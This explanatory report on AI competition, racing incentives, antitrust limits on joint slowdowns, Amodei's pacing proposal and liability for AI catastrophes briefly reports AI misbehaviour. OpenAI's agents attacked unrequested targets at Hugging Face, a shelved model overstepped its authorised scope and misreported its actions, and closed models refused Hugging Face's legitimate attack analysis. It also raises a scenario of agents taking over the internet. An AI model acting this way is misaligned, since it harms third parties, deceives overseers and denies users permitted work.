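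### When luck decides the winner

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and apply the model to governments racing for a military technology. A number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a higher score improves the chance of winning. If one side's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)). A score that is 0.3 higher gives a 57% chance of winning when m is 1 and 95% when m is 10.

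When decisiveness (m) is close to 0, a side gains almost nothing by cutting corners, so both choose complete safety. The risk generally rises with m. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about progress helps. When both sides learn how capable the other is, they race harder if their capabilities are close and relax if they are far apart. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge reduces the risk when m is below about 6 and increases it above that.

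Nobody knows the value of m for AI. It is expected to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, as most new frontier models do. It would be lower if the next big advance needed an idea nobody has had yet.

They illustrate the effects of information with two cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might well have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to launch their own satellite within four months.

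These cases fit the model, but they were not a fair test of it because its creators picked them. The missile case also shows a country building more weapons, which is different from building them less carefully.

Another version of the model is closer to commercial AI. The original counts only the winner's precautions, but an AI company that comes second still releases its system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make both sides' precautions count, the risk goes up, because each side still bears the full loss in its chance of winning from its own precautions but now gets only part of the benefit.

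A big lead isn't always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter rival that has fallen far behind may take more risks because it has little hope of catching up safely. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, examines a deal to keep such a rival out of the race, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous one. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons similarly promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear technology.

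People also take such risks for reasons other than rivalry. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some still worried until the first test, in July 1945. Germany, the rival they had been racing, had surrendered two months earlier, although the war with Japan continued.

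In all these models, precautions only slow a team down, so it is unsurprising that racing makes teams careless. Real companies can sometimes attract customers by being safer, so evidence from real industries matters more than these models.

### Where rivalry lowered quality

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. They make much more money from later repairs than from tests, and drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to come back the following year.

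For each garage, Bennett and colleagues counted the competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After they controlled for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that each extra competitor leads garages to pass a little over one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

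Some stations test only their own fleets, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when there were other garages nearby, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to better mechanics in busy areas. The effect also almost disappeared in cars built in 2001 or later, whose test is harder to cheat. New garages, which badly needed customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

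Carmakers seem to behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found fiercer competition led to more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran.

Scientists compete more for credit than for money, but competition for credit can have a similar effect. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A public database records how well each structure fits the experimental data, which makes the quality of the work unusually easy to compare.

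Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how often others would cite its structure. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to attract a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the structures of the more promising proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

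Allowing for the size and complexity of each protein reduced the gap in quality by only about 10%, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to study. Quality also fell less steeply with a protein's importance in the work of some publicly funded groups that try to cover as many proteins as possible and care less about being first. In a survey experiment, researchers in several fields said they would work faster and do fewer checks if they thought a project was very competitive.

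Other teams later repeated much of the rushed work and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. That is a lot of money, but the world also got the first versions sooner, and a blurry protein structure rarely hurts anyone before somebody improves it. If rushed work lets a pathogen escape, though, a second team can't reverse the escape by redoing the work.

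### Where safety held or improved

Until 1978, a federal board decided where US airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then began letting the airlines decide for themselves. New airlines entered the market, fares fell, and critics feared that airlines would cut spending on maintenance. But deaths per flight kept falling, as they had before, while the number of passengers more than tripled by 2019. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and a collision over Washington in January 2025, the large US airlines and their regional partners had no accident that killed more than one passenger.

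This shows that fierce price competition is compatible with an excellent safety record. It isn't evidence that competition made flying safer, because engines, navigation and pilot training were improving anyway, and no comparable group of airlines stayed under the old rules.

Congress had deregulated fares but not safety, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to license pilots, approve aircraft designs and inspect maintenance. Airlines also have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their own crews and are impossible to hide. Even so, in 1996 a fire brought down a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-fare airline, and killed all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators without their safety caps, and neither ValuJet nor the FAA had supervised the contractor properly.

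The best evidence that competition can save lives comes from English hospitals. In 2006 the National Health Service began requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. The government also fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital could earn more only by attracting more patients.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after the reform. The new rules applied to all of them, but a hospital in London had many nearby rivals that could take its patients, while one in a remote area had few. If competition helps, quality should have improved more at hospitals with more rivals. The paper estimated how much competition each hospital faced mainly from how far away patients lived, because an excellent hospital can attract so many patients that it looks like a monopoly even when it has rivals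 nearby.

The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, and that spending did not rise noticeably. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a separate study of the same reform, also found that heart-attack deaths fell in more competitive areas.

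Heart attack survival is a slightly awkward measure, because ambulances take those patients to the nearest hospital, while the patients who chose their hospital needed planned treatment, such as a new hip. Gaynor and colleagues reply that hospitals treat heart attacks with much of the same staff and equipment as other conditions, so survival is a good sign of general quality. The American Economic Association also mentions a 2015 study that found better management in hospitals with more competition, and good management could help every patient.

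### What does competition reward?

These results may arise because competition tends to improve only what buyers can judge and will pay for. English hospitals are a good test of this, because the government had already made them compete in a different way during the 1990s. Hospitals then competed mainly on price for contracts with local health authorities that knew little about the quality of care.

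Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, found that where competition was stronger, waiting times were shorter but heart-attack patients did worse. Propper and colleagues measured competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. They also made use of the fact that the government promoted competition until 1995 and actively discouraged it after 1997. The results fit the explanation well, because the authorities could easily see how long patients waited but not how well hospitals treated them.

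| Case | What rivals competed on | Who suffers from poor work | Effect on quality or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Passing the car | People who breathe the exhaust | Worse |
| Protein structures | Publishing first | Scientists who use the structure | Worse |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Price and waiting times | Patients | Worse |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Attracting patients at a fixed price | Patients | Better |
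| American airlines after 1978 | Fares and routes | Passengers and crew | Kept improving |

The 2006 reform fixed prices and gave patients more information at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. But fixed prices can't be enough to make competitors careful, because New York fixed the price of an emissions test and its garages competed by cheating. Patients want a hospital where they will survive, but drivers go to a garage for a certificate, and the people who breathe the exhaust aren't the garage's customers.

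Competition doesn't necessarily make developers more careful, even when people can judge the quality of their work. Any biologist can look up how good a protein structure is, but the credit still goes to whoever published it first. Car buyers in the 1950s understood what seat belts were for, but only about 2% bought them when Ford offered them as a $27 option.

The airlines are harder to explain this way, since passengers can't judge maintenance. The FAA checks it for them, but New York had inspectors too. They carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences. It probably helps that a crash is public and investigators work out its cause, while a garage can pass a car that should have failed without anyone noticing.

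Competition probably makes AI developers more careful about harm to their customers and less careful about harm to everyone else. A business won't keep paying for a model that deletes its files or insults its customers. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that terrorists can't use to make a pathogen, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Such safeguards can even put customers off, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems.

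The race model already includes a developer's incentive to avoid a catastrophe that would also harm it. In the model, a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else, and teams still cut corners.

### One supplier or several?

If rivalry makes developers careless, having only one developer would remove the cause. In the race model, a team with no rivals chooses complete safety. But everyone then depends on that team's work.

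On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Computers with other security software kept working. Engineers call heavy reliance on a single product a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting only one crop. In the 1840s, much of Ireland lived on a single variety of potato, and one disease ruined the harvest.

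Suppose any supplier has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year, and failures are independent. With one supplier, the chance of a failure that affects every customer at once is 2%. With five suppliers of equal size, the chance that all five fail in the same year is about three in a billion, but the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%.

Five suppliers are much better than one if a failure hurts only the supplier's own customers, as a bad software update does, but much worse if any single failure could hurt everyone, as an escaped pathogen might. In the second case, a lone supplier would have to be nearly five times as careless as each of the five for the five to be safer.

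Having more AI developers could make some failures less harmful and others more likely. If a popular model suddenly stopped working or gave dangerous medical advice, it would help to have alternatives. July's open letter made this point about closed models. But if a single developer could lose control of a model and endanger everybody, each additional developer at the frontier would be another chance for that to happen.

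Having several developers may also provide less protection than it would if their models failed independently. They train their models on similar data, hire one another's staff and copy methods that work, so their models may share the same flaws.

A lone developer might not stay careful, though. It would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and its staff could easily protect the sort of "cherished" errors that Kantrowitz found in secret projects. A lone developer would also be very hard to create. Even if all the American laboratories merged, they would still be racing the Chinese ones, and a government that feared losing might push the merged laboratory to hurry.

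One compromise is to let companies compete on price and service but hold them all to the same safety standards, as the United States does with airlines. That removes much of the advantage of skimping on safety and still leaves customers with other suppliers if one fails. It works for airlines partly because the FAA can draw on a century of crash investigations to judge whether an aircraft is safe. Regulators know much less about what makes a frontier model safe, and they can't spend a century learning it from disasters.

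## Should rival AI developers be allowed to agree to slow down?

In the race model, every team would be better off if all of them took more care, but a team that does so alone is less likely to win. Shared safety rules ease this problem for US airlines, but no federal regulator sets such rules for frontier AI. In September 2026, the head of one leading AI company therefore proposed that the company and its rivals slow down together, though doing so might be illegal.

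### Why the law distrusts such agreements

Suppose a town's three bakeries together sell 300 loaves a day at $3 each, and a loaf costs $2 to make. If they agree to bake only 200, the price might rise to $4, which would raise their combined profit from $300 to $400 a day. But the people who still buy bread would pay $200 more in total, and others would go without loaves they would have bought at $3.

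The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. If rivals simply agree to fix prices or restrict output, American courts treat the agreement as illegal without considering whether it was reasonable. For other kinds of cooperation, such as setting technical standards, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. They would probably do the same if AI developers agreed to run a common test of whether their models help people make biological weapons. An agreement to release every new model three months late looks much more like an agreement to restrict output.

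Good intentions are a poor antitrust defence for rivals who agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an American engineers' society's ban on members bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that low bids could lead to dangerous designs, but the Court held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

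Companies have also cooperated to make their products *less* safe. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay equipment for reducing exhaust pollution. In 2021 the European Union fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

The bread example leaves out bystanders. If the ovens filled the town with smoke, people downwind might be glad the bakeries had cut production. But the bakeries would choose whatever cut earned them the most money, which might be far from what the neighbours needed. Governments usually limit the smoke by law instead and let the bakeries compete on everything else.

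An antitrust waiver would let AI companies discuss their pace with less fear of being sued, but only Congress can protect them fully. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, can publish guidance on the talks they consider acceptable or say that they don't intend to challenge a particular plan. Guidance could reassure companies that they may share test results or warn one another about a dangerous flaw. It would reassure them much less about an agreement on pace, because neither step stops customers from suing, and customers who win can collect three times their losses.

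The US Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets companies coordinate for national defence under official supervision, and gives those that follow the approved plan a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

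### Amodei's September plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made his proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He was also alarmed by July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

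Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

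Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. This didn't slow Anthropic down, but any later agreement to slow down would depend on it, because an AI company could easily cheat by secretly training a model. Bakeries that agreed to limit their output would have the same problem, since each could make extra money by secretly baking more than its share.

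Amodei wanted the government to mediate the agreement on pace, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed about pacing frontier AI development and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

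President Trump and David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, rejected the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Washington called it a hoax. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei's essay requested.

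But on September 29 the White House announced a voluntary accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was therefore willing to encourage shared safety checks but not a shared limit on the pace of development.

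### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, leaving subscribers with less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

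The complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret meetings. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), it says the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It doesn't claim that their safety concerns are fake, and it may not need to, given the ruling in the engineers' case.

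The subscribers' main difficulty will be showing what the companies agreed to do. Calling for an industry slowdown is different from promising to delay a particular model, and the public statements contained no dates or limits. OpenAI's weeks of talks with its rivals could matter more, if they covered pace as well as safety methods. The subscribers would also have to show that progress was slower than it would otherwise have been. In November the evaluator METR reported that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The press doesn't appear to have reported any ruling in the case.

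The subscribers do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts have long allowed rivals to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A company can also slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law. In November Amodei emphasised both of these legally safer options.

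### The November sequel

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Under the pacing rule, it couldn't train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability until its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas.

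Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, although safety and security teams can use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Because researchers can keep using the previous model, a wait delays a company's research by less than its full length. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back by about 2 days and a 90-day wait by 15. If it would make research three times as fast, the setbacks are about 9 and 60 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps researchers only modestly, and a large effect once self-improvement accelerates, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it. A company would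 also lose the most at that point if it obeyed the rule and its rivals didn't.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building its next model, from November to at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

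These steps are more persuasive than an essay because Anthropic gave up time that its competitors could use. But Amodei calls them experiments, so the company can drop them at any time.

### Would a slowdown protect the leader?

Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that would preserve its lead.

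Whether a slowdown preserves the leading company's advantage depends on how it works. Suppose a rival is four months behind. If every company delays its next model by three months, the rival is still four months behind. But if no company may go beyond the current best model for three months, the rival can use that time to get within one month of the leader. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a newcomer further back could continue at full speed.

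The objection is stronger against a private agreement, because the leader would help choose the terms and could insist on ones that preserve its lead. Even a fair law could discourage newcomers if they expected expensive inspections once they neared the frontier. A rule that narrows the gap between rivals would also increase the temptation to cut corners, so it would need reliable enforcement.

### Who should set the pace?

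A second objection is that private companies would be making public policy. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. This is consistent with suing over a slowdown, because executives who can agree to be careful can also agree to stop, and voters can't remove them.

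Amodei could reply that private companies already decide how fast AI advances. When OpenAI or Google decides how soon to train a more powerful model, nobody outside the company votes on that either. An agreement to slow down would at least give legislators more time to act, and he has asked them to make the rules binding.

This reply justifies a temporary agreement better than a permanent one. AI affects many people who will never buy a subscription, and an agreement among companies gives them no say. If officials approved the terms, published them and set an end date, the public could at least see the terms and object to them.

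### Would China overtake?

An American slowdown wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States. He wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If new models tripled the speed of research, a 90-day wait with each generation of models would set the American laboratories back about two months, and three generations would use up a six-month lead.

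This assumes that Chinese companies wouldn't slow down too. Some of them train on the outputs of American models, so they would probably slow somewhat if there were no better American models to copy. That might preserve part of the American lead, but China's best laboratories can also make progress without American help.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the idea that a country becomes safer by giving up AI regulation to win a race. He argues that technological leads don't last, and cites a comparison in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also thinks good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Above all, he argues that weak rules create dangers at home, such as AI that nobody can control and easier access to biological weapons. In his view, if every country drops its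 safeguards to keep up with the others, all of them end up more exposed to these dangers.

The first part of this argument has held up less well than the last. The best open models are mostly Chinese, and Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability didn't shrink between October 2025 and May 2026. A gap in test scores can shrink while the delay in months stays much the same. Recursive self-improvement would also make a short lead more valuable. If progress became twice as fast, a six-month lead would be worth as much as a 12-month lead was before.

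Abiri's claim that regulation can speed up innovation probably holds for some rules and not others. Clear safety standards might do so by attracting cautious customers, but a mandatory waiting period is meant to slow companies down.

His strongest point is that being ahead doesn't protect a country from its own mistakes. If an American company loses control of a model, having built the best one in the world doesn't make Americans any safer. A lead is still useful against a hostile government, and the United States could lose it by imposing slow or pointless rules. So a delay makes sense if it reduces the danger of an accident by more than it increases the danger from falling behind. A delay of a few weeks to secure a model against theft is probably justified, particularly since a theft would give the lead away anyway. A halt of several years without China would be much harder to justify.

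### What would each option need?

| Option | What it needs | Who could still go at full speed | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company slows down alone | Its own decision | All its rivals | Very low |
| Talks under government supervision | A willing administration | Companies that stay away, and foreign ones | Low if a law protects the talks |
| Antitrust waiver | An act of Congress, for full protection | Companies that refuse or cheat, and foreign ones | Low in the US |
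| Binding law for all | Congress and the president, or a two-thirds vote in both houses | Foreign companies | Very low for companies that obey |

Acting alone is the easiest option, and Amodei believes it can influence other companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's use of evaluators also supports his view. But accepting inspection is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than losing time. The day before Anthropic announced its delays, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement.

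An antitrust waiver removes a legal obstacle but doesn't give companies a reason to slow down. They would still have to agree on terms and catch anyone who broke them. The waiver also wouldn't protect them in the EU, which stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004.

Binding law is the best way to set the pace of AI development. It removes the need for a deal among rivals, covers companies that would have refused one, and leaves the decision to people voters can remove. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want an AI bill. Trump could veto it, and Democrats couldn't override him without Republican votes.

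Supervised talks are therefore the most realistic way to get a joint slowdown soon. The administration already has an accord with the main companies, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it was considering making the accord legally binding. Officials could add a short waiting period that expires unless they renew it, and have the embedded evaluators check that every company complies. Using the Defense Production Act would also give the companies some protection from lawsuits by their subscribers.

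## Will markets, courts and public reaction correct the danger in time?

Congress has not set a pace for AI development, and the leading companies may be unable to agree on one. Apart from a few state safety laws, Americans therefore depend largely on markets, courts and public reaction to correct the danger. This can work even after a very large accident. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP's share price roughly halved, its chief executive left, the government tightened offshore drilling rules, and the company eventually paid about $65 billion. BP could pay because it had plenty of assets to sell. A spill ten times as costly would have bankrupted it and left most of the victims with nothing.

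### Customers punish the faults they notice

Reputation, like competition, mainly protects a company's own customers. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its own actions properly (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

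OpenAI gave up a product launch despite fierce competition, which is good evidence that companies can correct themselves before anyone gets hurt. But both faults would also have annoyed customers, so the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would shelve a model that its customers loved and that endangered only other people. OpenAI also made the decision two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when another embarrassing incident would have been especially damaging.

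Companies in the same industry partly share a reputation, which weakens each one's reason to protect it. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation and killed nobody, but the public turned against the whole nuclear industry, including its most careful operators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how the operators realised they were "hostages of each other". They set up an institute to inspect every plant, and their jointly owned insurer now requires them to be members of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums.

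Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, although a federal regulator backs it with the power to revoke licences. The case is also the most encouraging precedent for AI. But it took an accident to persuade the operators, and they were lucky that it was small.

### A firm can lose only what it owns

Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers, which reputation does badly. But a bankrupt company can't pay, and its owners know this in advance. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the resulting incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they don't own enough to pay what a court might order.

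Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the victims can recover no more than the $10 billion the firm owns, so the firm expects to pay at most 1% of that, or $0.1 billion. If the firm could eliminate the risk for $1 billion, society would avoid $10 billion of expected harm, but the firm would save at most $0.1 billion. A manager who cared only about money would therefore refuse to spend the $1 billion.

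The table keeps the firm and the 1% risk the same and changes only the size of the disaster.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Most the firm expects to pay | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.01 billion | $0.01 billion | 100% |
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 10% |
| $1,000 billion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 1% |

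Lawsuits give a firm the right incentive until the harm exceeds what the firm owns. Beyond that point, a disaster ten times worse costs the firm nothing extra.

Trout credits the economist Randolph Beard with identifying a small effect in the other direction. A firm that goes bankrupt loses everything anyway, so money it has already spent on precautions comes out of what the victims would have received. The likelier bankruptcy is, the less precautions effectively cost the firm. At a 50% risk of bankruptcy, $1 billion of precautions effectively costs it $0.5 billion. At a 1% risk, the saving is only 1%, so the effect does almost nothing to prevent rare catastrophes.

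The judgment-proof problem affects real companies. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), one of the studies Trout cites, examined oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required them to carry a form of insurance. Environmental damage fell, and many small producers left the business, presumably because they had been profitable only while others paid for their accidents.

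In 2025 Trout considered whether AI companies are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe. He asked whether they could pay $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, that many AI startups couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if their investors kept supporting them. He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay wasn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and he thinks the race for customers affects their decisions more.

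That is convincing for a $20 billion accident, but the worst cases could cost far more. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion, or 800 times as much. No company in the world could pay damages of that size. The victims of an engineered pandemic would also struggle to prove which model, if any, had helped someone create the pathogen.

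LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to cover uninsurable catastrophes. After a minor accident, a court would make the firm pay for the risk that the same practice could cause a catastrophe, while the firm still has the money. In the $1,000 billion example, suppose the practice causes 10,000 minor accidents for every catastrophe. An extra $100 million per accident would then make the firm bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe. With only 100 minor accidents per catastrophe, the extra damages would have to be $10 billion each time, and the first award would take everything the firm owned. Punitive damages therefore work best when a technology causes many minor accidents before a catastrophe. They also require a judge to estimate how often minor accidents turn into catastrophes, and AI experts can't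 agree on numbers of that sort.

### The cap on nuclear liability

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could ruin them, and insurers together offered only $60 million of cover per plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that a very bad accident could do up to $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million, 8% of that estimate. Insurers would cover the first $60 million, and the government promised to pay the remaining $500 million.

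The cap is much higher today, and the industry pays the damages up to it. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any costs beyond that. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima accident would cost about $120 billion, more than seven times the American cap.

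The act's critics call the cap a subsidy because it lets operators ignore the cost of the worst accidents. They are right, but bankruptcy would let most operators ignore that cost anyway, and $16 billion is more than victims could collect from many individual power companies. Each operator also has a reason to care how well the others run their plants, because it may have to pay for their accidents.

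Still, the market didn't solve the problem by itself. Investors and insurers declined to cover the worst case, which might have been a sensible judgment of the technology. Congress wanted nuclear power enough to overrule them and leave the public with the remaining risk. It also relied on federal licensing and inspection, rather than the threat of lawsuits, to make a serious accident unlikely. A government that wants to win an AI race could easily leave the public with the risk and neglect the licensing and inspection.

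### Are insurers pricing AI risk or excluding it?

Insurance can correct bad incentives because it makes a firm pay every year for the risk of a distant disaster. If an insurer fully covered the $1,000 billion disaster, it would have to charge at least $10 billion for the 1% risk. The firm would then have a strong reason to spend $1 billion on removing the risk. Insurers can also have a reason to prevent harm that an individual customer ignores. In LawAI's example, fireproofing a house also protects the houses next door. The owner gets only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gets nearly all of it.

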